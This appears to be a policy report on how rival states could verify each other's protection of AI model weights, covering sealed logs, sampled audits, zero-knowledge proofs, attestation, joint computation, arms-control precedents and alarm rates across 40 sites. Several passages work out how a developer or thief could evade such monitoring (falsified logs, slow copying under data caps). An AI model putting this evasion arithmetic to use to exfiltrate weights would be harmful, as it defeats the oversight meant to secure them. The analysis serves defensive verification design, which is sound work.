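A hash alone may not keep the log secret. If the log contains only one whole number from 0 to 1,000, the verifier can hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matches. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the log before hashing it and keeping that number secret until it reveals the log.

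The developer can also reveal only part of a log. It hashes each entry together with a random number, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. To reveal one entry in a log of a million, it gives the verifier that entry, its random number and about 20 hashes. The verifier can then recompute the final hash without reading any other entry.

For example, a weight store on a research cluster might normally send out 0.2 gigabytes an hour, or 4.8 gigabytes a day, and the agreement might cap outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day.

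1. Each midnight, the developer signs a statement that the day's outbound volume stayed below the cap. The statement includes the hash of the hourly log.
2. Ninety days later, the two sides hold a draw that gives the day a 1 percent chance of selection.
3. If the draw selects the day, the developer sends the log and its random number. The verifier recomputes the hash and adds up the hourly totals.

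Neither side should control the draw. A developer that knew the dates in advance would lie only on other days, and a verifier that could choose them might ask for the day of its own attempted break-in to see how much the developer had recorded. Instead, each side can send the other the hash of a secret random number, and then both can reveal their numbers and combine them to select the dates. If the developer says it has lost a selected log, the verifier has to treat the developer's statement about that day as false, because otherwise the developer could easily cheat by losing logs.

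Suppose the developer signs one false statement, perhaps to hide a theft or a secret transfer of the weights to its own government. The draw has a 99 percent chance of missing that day. If the developer signs 100 false statements and the selections are independent, the chance that none is selected is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The developer would need to lie on almost 300 days before the verifier had a 95 percent chance of catching it.

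| Share of days opened | Days opened per year | One false day escapes | Ten false days all escape | 100 false days all escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.65 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 18 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 36.5 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 73 | 80% | 11% | Practically none |

Opening the logs from 1 percent of days is therefore a reasonable check on a developer that lies habitually, but a very weak check on a single theft. A fast theft takes only hours, so one false statement may be enough to hide it. If a thief copies slowly over 93 days, the draw has a 61 percent chance of selecting at least one of those days. But the log from the first day can't be opened until day 91, when the copy is nearly complete.

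A theft can also happen without any false statement. The cap leaves room for 5.2 gigabytes a day above normal traffic, enough to copy a 250-gigabyte version of the model in 48 days. A second cap of 500 gigabytes on any 90-day period would leave room for only 68 gigabytes above normal traffic in that period, so the same theft would take about eleven months.

### What the seal doesn't show

All these probabilities assume that a lying developer seals an accurate log and then signs a false statement about it. A more careful one would falsify the log before sealing it. The hash would then match, the hourly totals would add up to less than 10 gigabytes, and opening the entries for every day of the year would not reveal the lie. The 99 percent and 37 percent are therefore the minimum chances that a competent cheat would escape detection.

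The seal still makes that lie riskier, because the developer has to invent the log that same day, before it knows what other evidence will appear. If a whistleblower or a network company's bill later shows that 900 gigabytes were sent out on June 2, the developer can't replace the sealed log with one that matches.

For anything stronger, the verifier has to trust the meter that wrote the log and know that no cable bypasses it, which is the problem of sensor authenticity. A verifier that fully trusted the meter could have it sign the daily answer and skip the draw. Sealed logs are more useful for records that exist only in the developer's own software, such as approvals and repair dates.

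### Proofs that keep the log closed

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data that makes it true. In the weight store example, the developer would first seal the log as before. It would then write the rule as arithmetic (the 24 hourly totals add up to less than 10 gigabytes) and run a program that produces a proof that the sealed log satisfies it. The verifier checks the proof against the log's hash and learns that the rule holds, but not the hourly totals.

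This would raise the daily chance of catching a mismatch between statement and log from 1 percent to near certainty, and the developer would never have to open a log for that purpose. It would also work for access lists. A developer could prove, without naming anyone, that every account on a sealed list has two valid signatures from managers on another sealed list.

The verifier still learns the answer and when it arrived, so a missing proof can reveal as much as an admission. The proof also cannot detect a false log, and it works only for rules that a computer can evaluate.

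Some cryptocurrencies already use zero-knowledge proofs to hide payment details, so the basic technique works in practice. Proving a sum of 24 numbers should be easy, but proving something about millions of log entries from many kinds of equipment would take much more computing and a lot of careful programming, and a bug could cause a false proof to be accepted.

### Proof of which program is running

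Remote attestation addresses part of the problem of false logs by giving the verifier evidence about the program that writes the log. A chip in the machine holds a private key. When the machine starts, the chip records the hash of each piece of software before that software runs. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the recorded hashes. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software that both sides have examined.

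If everything works, the verifier knows that a machine with a genuine chip loaded the approved logging program. The verifier still doesn't know whether that program has a flaw, whether its input data are real, or whether the developer has another machine elsewhere.

Attestation can also unintentionally reveal security weaknesses. A hash identifies an exact version of a program, and a rival can look up that version's known flaws. The developer could limit this by attesting only the small logging program and keeping it on a machine that does nothing else. A neutral party could also check the full set of hashes and report only whether they match the approved ones.

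The technology is not yet secure enough to rely on against a state. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips. They note that some security features of this type are already common in AI chips, but they also describe severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. For example, a Chinese verifier might reasonably wonder whether an American chipmaker had given its own government a copy of the signing keys.

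Baker and colleagues want open hardware designs that many experts have examined, and methods for scanning a finished chip to check whether it matches its design. Without substantial progress on these problems, they expect a determined state could probably get around both the features built into chips and separate devices attached to them.

### What SCRAM pools

Joint computation, also called secure multi-party computation, lets several parties calculate a result from their data without showing the data to each other. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presents the closest example to sharing security telemetry, an MIT platform of the same name for measuring cyber risk. Companies wanted to know which security failures cost the most, but few would tell their competitors how often attackers had succeeded against them.

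Each company fills in the same spreadsheet and encrypts it. The encryption is homomorphic, so a computer can do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers. If three companies enter losses of 4, 9 and 2, the central server adds the encrypted values and gets an encrypted 15, but it can't read the losses or the total. Every company must then use its own secret key to help unlock the result, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. A company protects itself by agreeing to unlock only the result, as MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments* also explains.

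The first trial involved a handful of large firms. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, reports the results of a later trial with 25 firms, whose combined revenues exceeded $23 billion. The firms rated themselves on 22 controls and reported incidents between January 2021 and June 2023 that had cost more than $5,000. The researchers received averages, counts and total losses, but no individual answers.

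That secrecy made the data harder to check. An automatic test examined each spreadsheet before upload, but the researchers couldn't clean the data in the usual way. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that one firm had formatted its data wrongly in an earlier SCRAM computation. It also describes the system as a fairly simple prototype where people typed data into terminals with no network connection. The 25 firms were surprised by how low the total losses were, and several suspected that the most security-conscious companies had been the ones to volunteer. Rival states using such a system would also have to worry about deliberate lies.

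Totals can also reveal more than the participants expect. Reynolds and colleagues list total losses of $0 for failing to install updates on time. Since a loss can't be negative, a reader can tell that none of the 25 firms reported such a loss. Failing to test backups and failing to store them offline each account for exactly $75,000. SCRAM splits the cost of an incident evenly among the controls that failed, so a reader might guess that both figures came from one incident at one firm.

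In an MIT thesis, Magrefty (2024) showed mathematically that SCRAM's results can reveal sensitive information about individual participants. Existing privacy methods work poorly for groups as small as SCRAM's. Magrefty proposes alternatives, such as adding randomness to each answer or reporting clusters of similar values, but these make the results less exact.

An agreement on AI might involve even fewer companies. If one American and one Chinese developer jointly compute their total number of late repairs, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's. With three developers from each country, each government could subtract its own side's total and learn the other side's, but not which developer was responsible. That protects the developers, but it doesn't help a verifier that needs to know whether a particular developer is secure.

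Joint computation may be more useful when both sides have information to protect. For example, a verifier might know the fingerprints of malware that a third country uses, and the developer might have records of every program on its machines. The computation could show whether the two lists overlap without revealing either in full. But the verifier could add an ordinary program's fingerprint to its list to find out whether the developer uses that program, so the two sides would need to limit the verifier's queries.

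The underlying methods are more mature than SCRAM. Reynolds and colleagues mention uses in Danish auctions and in a study of the gender wage gap. *Benchmarking Secure Multiparty Computation Frameworks for Real-World Workloads in Diverse Network Settings* (Harth-Kitzerow, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports large speed gains in recent years, and *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) describes how banks could calculate their joint risk without revealing their portfolios. Participants in most of these cases have little reason to falsify their inputs, but a developer hiding a theft would have a strong incentive to do so.

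### Someone who sees everything

A trusted third party can read the raw records, ask questions about them, and tell the verifier only whether the developer meets the agreed standard. FedRAMP plays a similar role, since it can demand details that agencies don't normally see. Third-party review is the most mature of the methods, because auditors have always worked this way. It's also the only one that handles network maps well. A person can notice an unmonitored route on a map and check where it leads, while none of the cryptographic methods can prove that a map is complete.

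The third party then becomes a target. Help Net Security reports that companies often refused to pool their incident data through an intermediary because attackers might breach the intermediary or it might disclose the data by accident. A body that held lists of the security flaws at every leading AI developer would attract intelligence services. It could reduce the danger by reading the records only on each developer's premises, but a rival could still try to recruit one of its inspectors.

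The verifier must also trust the inspectors. Rival states may struggle to agree on inspectors whom neither could pressure or bribe, and the verifier is unlikely to notice a mistake in a one-word report. A protected program inside a jointly verified data center might eventually do some of the inspectors' work, but only for questions that a computer can answer.

### What could go to a rival

Only one of the five streams, outbound volume from a weight store, seems safe to share in close to its original form. The table shows one possible division.

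| Stream | Send to the rival promptly | Send to the rival later | Show only to a neutral inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound volume | A daily answer on whether it stayed below the cap, with a sealed log | Hourly totals for selected days | Destinations |
| Access logs | Nothing | The number of readers and a proof that each has approval | Names, times and files |
| Flaw lists | Nothing | Quarterly totals of timely, late and long-open repairs | Open flaws and affected software |
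| Alerts | Nothing | Notice of a confirmed theft | Individual alerts and how the sensors work |
| Network maps | Nothing | Nothing | The full map |

Sharing outbound volume is easiest to justify for a research cluster, since a cap is of little use on machines that serve customers. Even the daily answer could help a thief confirm that he had bypassed the meter. That risk seems acceptable, because he would already need access to the weights and a way to get them out, and without some timely information the verifier would be no better off than with an annual audit.

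Whether to share access logs and flaw lists is harder to decide. Quarterly totals would reveal little sensitive information, but a developer could easily falsify them, so their value depends on an inspector comparing some of them with the real records. Publishing the deadline for repairs is less risky than publishing which repairs are late.

Alerts should stay with the developer and perhaps a neutral inspector until the developer has finished responding. Other states should be notified of a confirmed theft sooner, because the thief already has the weights and they may need to prepare for a copy outside anyone's control. If a rival that receives the notice is the thief, it learns that the developer has discovered the theft, and the developer may lose a chance to trace the copy. The developer could ask for a few days' delay to trace it first, but a long delay would leave the other states relying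 on safeguards that no longer work.

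## What continuous assurance between rival states would require

Daily reports to a rival state about the machines that hold model weights would be new, even if each report were a single yes-or-no answer. But the United States and Russia monitored each other's missiles for decades, partly through inspectors who lived beside a missile factory.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty politically possible.

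One problem was a factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. It had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's. A satellite couldn't show which missile was inside a closed canister, so the treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and monitor its gates around the clock. They could measure outgoing vehicles, look inside any that were big enough to carry a banned missile, and have eight canisters a year opened. They also had an X-ray machine for checking closed canisters. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the banned Pershing II.

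Both governments could tolerate this because the inspectors checked what left the plant without entering the workshops. The Americans learned how many missiles Votkinsk shipped, which the Soviet military would rather have kept secret, but they couldn't use that number to steal or disable a missile. But in March 1990 the two sides disagreed about how the X-ray machine should operate, and the plant shipped several missiles without letting the inspectors scan them. They settled the dispute within weeks, and the treaty survived.

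Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, although Americans stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty until December 2009. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have detected the missile, because a design bureau in another city developed it.

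A sealed meter on the outgoing cable from a store of model weights works much like the Votkinsk gate. The verifier checks what leaves and learns little about the work inside. But a model can also leave on any other cable or on a disk in someone's bag, whereas a missile is hard to move without a large vehicle.

### Missile data on tape

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements, such as its acceleration, to the ground. Engineers call this telemetry, and a rival who receives it can estimate how much weight the missile carries and how many warheads it releases. The 1991 START I treaty required both sides to broadcast these measurements and exchange recordings of them after each test. The treaty also banned encrypting them, with limited exceptions.

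Each side was already monitoring the other's missile tests with ships, aircraft and ground stations, so exchanging telemetry mostly made existing spying more reliable. The data showed how a missile performed on one flight. Security telemetry is more dangerous to share because it can reveal a weakness that has not been fixed.

START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and replaced the full exchange with data on an equal number of launches from each side, up to five a year. Russia was testing new missiles at the time and the United States was not, so a full exchange would have revealed much more about Russia's. New START also dropped the resident inspectors but kept on-site inspections, up to 18 a year by each side. During some of them, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide what they looked like,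 as long as the inspectors could still count them.

Those inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States then withheld its own notifications and missile telemetry. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Hotlines for computer attacks

The closest precedent for sharing security data is much more modest. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to link their countries' computer emergency response teams, which help organizations deal with cyberattacks. The teams would exchange technical signs of malware that appeared to come from the other's territory. The two governments would also use an existing line between their nuclear risk reduction centers to ask about serious incidents, and set up a direct telephone line between senior officials.

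The United States and Russia would each share what they knew about attackers without having to disclose their own defenses. That made the arrangement tolerable, but it also means it sets no precedent for sharing lists of failing controls. Regular cooperation largely ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The nuclear line stayed open, and the United States used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election.

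In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a similar channel for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing a channel for "SI incidents," short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council describing one for "AI incidents." ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before talks in November that the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct way to send alerts.

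As of that month, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a disagreement over who decides what counts as a serious national security threat. China wanted reciprocity and objected to one side setting the definition alone. If the two governments agreed that stolen weights count as an incident, they could use the channel to warn of a theft, but it would not show whether either side's weights were safe beforehand.

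### What the AI proposals would check

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement lists developing security measures as one reason to buy time, but it doesn't mention verification or how one state would check another's security.

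Most of the more detailed proposals concern computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations today, but could after several years of serious effort. The states would install special-purpose verification hardware in each data center and build another data center that both sides oversee.

Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* how the jointly overseen data center might work. For example, a developer might have to show that it trained a model only on permitted data.

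1. While the developer trains the model on its own machines, the verification hardware produces commitments to the data, much like those for sealed logs.
2. The developer later brings the data to the joint data center, where a program checks that they match the commitments.
3. Another program tests whether the training followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

The verifier can keep its tests secret too, so that the developer can't prepare for them. Harack argues that a program has an advantage over a human inspector here, because both sides can check in advance that it won't keep or send anything beyond the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of private testing on a small scale. But they used a commercial confidential computing product, and Harack doubts that current versions of the technology would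 stop a determined great power.

Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The aim is to find out which models, data and code a state uses, and whether it has hidden data centers. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, so states could start with those.

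Their proposal covers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, but a thief could use a stolen model with far fewer. One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory. That is enough to hold a one-terabyte model, though with little room to run it, and more than enough for a 250-gigabyte version. A stolen copy on a few such servers could therefore escape all the technical layers, and a whistleblower or a spy would have to find it.

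The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that favors halting or limiting AI development, comes closest to checking security directly. In MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper on verification, inspectors like those under START would count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras. MIRI considers this possible almost immediately with current technology. But the summary doesn't set a standard for the security audit, and its approach to monitoring running copies, like the paper's, works only if the weights are already secure.

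| Proposal | What it would verify | How it deals with theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on computations in data centers | Protects secrets during verification; the joint data center must itself be very secure |
| Baker and colleagues | Models, data and code used on thousands of chips | Makes protection against theft a condition for the verification methods |
| MIRI | Location of chips, large training runs and test results | Includes security audits, but assumes secure weights when monitoring running copies |

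Early engineering work has the same emphasis. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of H200 chips to check a claim about computing by repeating the calculation. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists examples of claims to check, such as whether chips are only running models and not training them, and whether a running model is one that passed certain tests, but none of the examples concerns theft. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat verification methods on its servers and publish the results, including failures.

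Security is also harder to verify this way. If a developer says that a calculation produced a certain result, a verifier can repeat part of it on trusted machines and compare. A verifier can't rerun past events to see whether an engineer opened the weight store. The joint data center could check a sealed access log against the rules, but not whether the log is true. Requiring developers to bring their weights there for testing would also create a new security problem, because each model would have one more copy to protect, in a building where a rival's staff work.

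### An agreement covering 40 sites

Suppose two states agree to protect the weights of their most capable models, which are held at 30 sites in state A and 10 in state B. They first need a baseline, so each state lists its sites and the models they hold, inspectors visit every site once, and the two sides agree on which controls must work. The INF Treaty began similarly, with inspections in the summer of 1988 to check the lists the two sides had exchanged. The list of AI sites must include research clusters, and each state should give notice before moving weights to a new site. Neither the list nor the visits can rule out undeclared sites.

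The obligations also have to seem fair to both states, which is difficult if one has more sites than the other. Suppose A has 30 sites and B has 10. If each state may make 10 visits a year, A can visit all of B's sites annually, while B needs three years to visit all of A's. If every site is visited once a year, A has to admit inspectors three times as often as B. Fairness is also difficult if one state's developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as China's DeepSeek has done, because they give up nothing by promising to protect those weights from theft. The agreement should probably cover only unpublished models, even though this could leave one state with many more covered sites than the other.

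The two sides also need a signal that reveals little beyond whether each site is complying. For example, a sealed meter at each site could send an hourly message confirming that outbound data stayed below the agreed limit, the seals are closed and the meter is working. The message would contain no server names, software versions or alerts. Hourly messages let the other state learn of a problem much sooner than daily ones, but they are riskier because a thief who can read them has 24 chances a day to find out how much data he can send unnoticed.

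The agreement also needs rules for missing signals. Iran's control of the recordings from the IAEA's cameras is a good reason to send at least the hashes out of the country as the meter records the data. A stricter rule would have the host disconnect the weight store from outside networks whenever the signal stops, so that a thief couldn't use an outage to copy the weights over the usual cable. But a rival could then halt a developer's research by jamming the signal. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. The host could keep control of the disconnection but promise to carry it out whenever the signal stops, and the meter's stored records would later show whether it had.

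If an anomaly remains unexplained, inspectors should be able to visit quickly. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and the host had nine hours to get them to a site once they had named it. With similar rules, inspectors could reach a data center within about two days. A thief with a 10-megabit-per-second connection needs 2.3 days to copy a 250-gigabyte model, so inspectors might arrive before he finished. If his connection were faster, they could only investigate afterwards. Inspectors would need to see the meter, the seals and the cables, but the host could cover screens and unrelated equipment, much as New START let hosts cover warheads.

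Finally, the verifier needs responses milder than leaving the treaty. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty five years before withdrawing, and nothing it did in between settled the dispute. An AI agreement could set out these responses in advance.

| Time after the failed signal | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The meter repeats the reading, and the host disconnects the weight store if it fails again |
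| 1 day | The host explains the cause and hands over the meter's stored records |
| 3 days | Inspectors visit if the records don't support the explanation |
| 30 days | A joint commission discusses any dispute that remains |
| 60 days | The other state may stop sending signals from a few of its own sites |

The times are only examples. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure. The verifier could then object to a blocked visit without first proving theft. Matching suspensions need a limit and a way to undo them, or the two sides may keep suspending signals in response to each other until no site sends any.

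### Thirty-five false alarms a year

Even a very reliable signal will cause many false alarms across 40 sites. At one signal an hour, the sites send 350,400 signals a year. If one in 10,000 is a false alarm, that makes about 35 a year, or one every ten days.

New START allowed the two states 36 inspections a year between them. Visiting after every alarm would use almost that many, and inspectors would nearly always find a faulty meter or a broken cable. If a real theft triggered the signal once every five years, only about one alarm in 176 would be real.

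With 30 sites, state A would also have about 26 false alarms a year, compared with nine in state B. A politician in B might think that A was cheating three times as often, though the equipment in both countries is equally reliable. Comparing rates per site avoids this mistake, but honest sites still differ by chance. Among 40 honest sites that each average fewer than one false alarm a year, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one has four or more in a year, enough to look suspicious.

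The verifier can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second consecutive failed signal before raising an alarm. Some false alarms would remain, because a broken meter often stays broken. If one failure in ten lasts into the next hour, the 40 sites would together produce three or four false alarms a year, compared with about one in 285 years if failures in consecutive hours were independent. Waiting also gives a thief another hour, enough to copy 4.5 gigabytes at 10 megabits per second or 450 gigabytes at 1 gigabit per second. It is therefore reasonable only at sites with slow outgoing connections.

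Sending one signal a day instead of one an hour would cut false alarms to about 1.5 a year, if each signal were just as likely to fail as before. But a thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a one-terabyte model several times between signals.

It seems better to keep the hourly signal and sort the alarms. The meter can answer a test message, and the host can supply stored records that the meter signed when it made them. If this explains nine alarms in ten but none of the real thefts, three or four unexplained alarms remain each year. Each has about a 5 percent chance of being real, which is enough to justify a visit but not an accusation.

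Some thieves will have good explanations, especially if the host is helping them. The verifier could also visit after one in five of the explained alarms, chosen at random. That would add about six visits, bringing the total to around ten a year, and each false explanation would have a 20 percent chance of leading to a visit. The number of visits needs a cap, because a verifier that wanted spies in a data center could damage the connection and then demand an inspection.

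Governments can act on false alarms before anyone checks them properly. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to produce a report that falsely stated a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and the military called off its plan to board the ship. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the incident. A monitoring agreement should require a person to check the original records before a government acts on an alarm.

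### Three designs

The two states could rely on annual inspections, random visits, or hourly signals combined with visits. To compare these options, suppose that the first two each use 40 visits a year, an average of one per site, and that inspectors find every lapse. In one case, a forgotten account can read the weights. In the other, a thief copies the weights through the metered cable fast enough to exceed the limit.

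| | Annual inspections | Random visits | Hourly signals and visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 40 | 40 | 40 planned and about 10 after alarms |
| Average delay, forgotten account | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Average delay, theft through the cable | 6 months, if the logs survive | 12 months, if the logs survive | About half an hour |
| Secrets exposed | What inspectors see after the host has prepared | More, because the host has less time to hide unrelated work | The same as annual inspections, plus whether each site stays below its limit each hour |
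| Political cost | Lowest | High, since foreigners may arrive on any day | High, since a rival's equipment stays in the building |

Random visits take longer on average to find a lapse, but the host can't plan around them. Doubling them to 80 a year would cut the average delay to six months. This would be a reasonable choice for states that mainly suspect each other of deliberate violations and can accept surprise visits.

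Hourly signals have a large advantage only for theft through the cable. They don't reveal the forgotten account, so the combined design keeps the annual inspections. They also miss a disk that someone carries out, or a slow copy that stays below the limit. But annual and random visits have almost no chance of interrupting any theft, so only the combined design is much use for stopping a copy or quickly warning others about it.

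A sensible first version might cover a few research clusters with slow outgoing connections. The two states could test it on a site that holds a worthless dummy model. This would show the actual rate of false alarms, which is still unknown and matters more than any other number in these calculations. In 1988, before agreeing on new rules for verifying nuclear tests, American and Soviet scientists measured an explosion at each other's test site to compare their methods. Amodo cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a template for work on AI.

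### Would any state accept this?

Both governments might refuse even if all these calculations are right. Both states probably have spies trying to steal the other's models, and security data could help those spies. Inspectors could be intelligence officers, and a sealed meter could hide a transmitter. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

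Recent politics support the skeptic. On November 19, 2026, President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and President Xi agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety the same day, but the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chip sales to China just before they met, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The older agreements with Russia have also ended or largely stopped working, so a government might reasonably ask why it should reveal secrets for an arrangement that may last only a few years.

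Governments that oppose on-site inspection can come to accept it. Soviet officials described it for decades as a cover for spying, yet they later let Americans live beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, mostly because the Soviet leadership and its interest in an agreement had changed. A serious theft, or a criminal group running a stolen model, could change governments' interests in the same way.

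The risk from the verifier's equipment is also manageable. The verifier could supply ten identical meters, and the host could pick one at random to install and take several of the others apart. The host would have a good chance of finding a transmitter if the verifier had hidden one in every meter, and if only one meter had a transmitter, the host would have a one in ten chance of installing that meter. The two states could also build the meters together.

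Outside evaluators might also do some of the checking without any foreigners entering the building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes that AI companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, to check whether the companies keep their commitments. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, according to his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They could check security as well, but the Chinese government would have little reason to believe an American evaluator about an American company. Amodei leaves coordination with authoritarian governments to the last of his three steps and acknowledges that verifying compliance would be difficult.

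The skeptic's objection probably still holds for flaw lists, live alerts and network maps, but it is weaker for a meter that reports only whether outbound data stayed below a limit. But as of December 2026, neither government seems ready to put such a meter in its leading developers' buildings. They could more easily agree to report confirmed thefts of model weights through the new incident channel. That would require no inspectors or sensors, and it would give each government a reason to work out which models the other needs to hear about.
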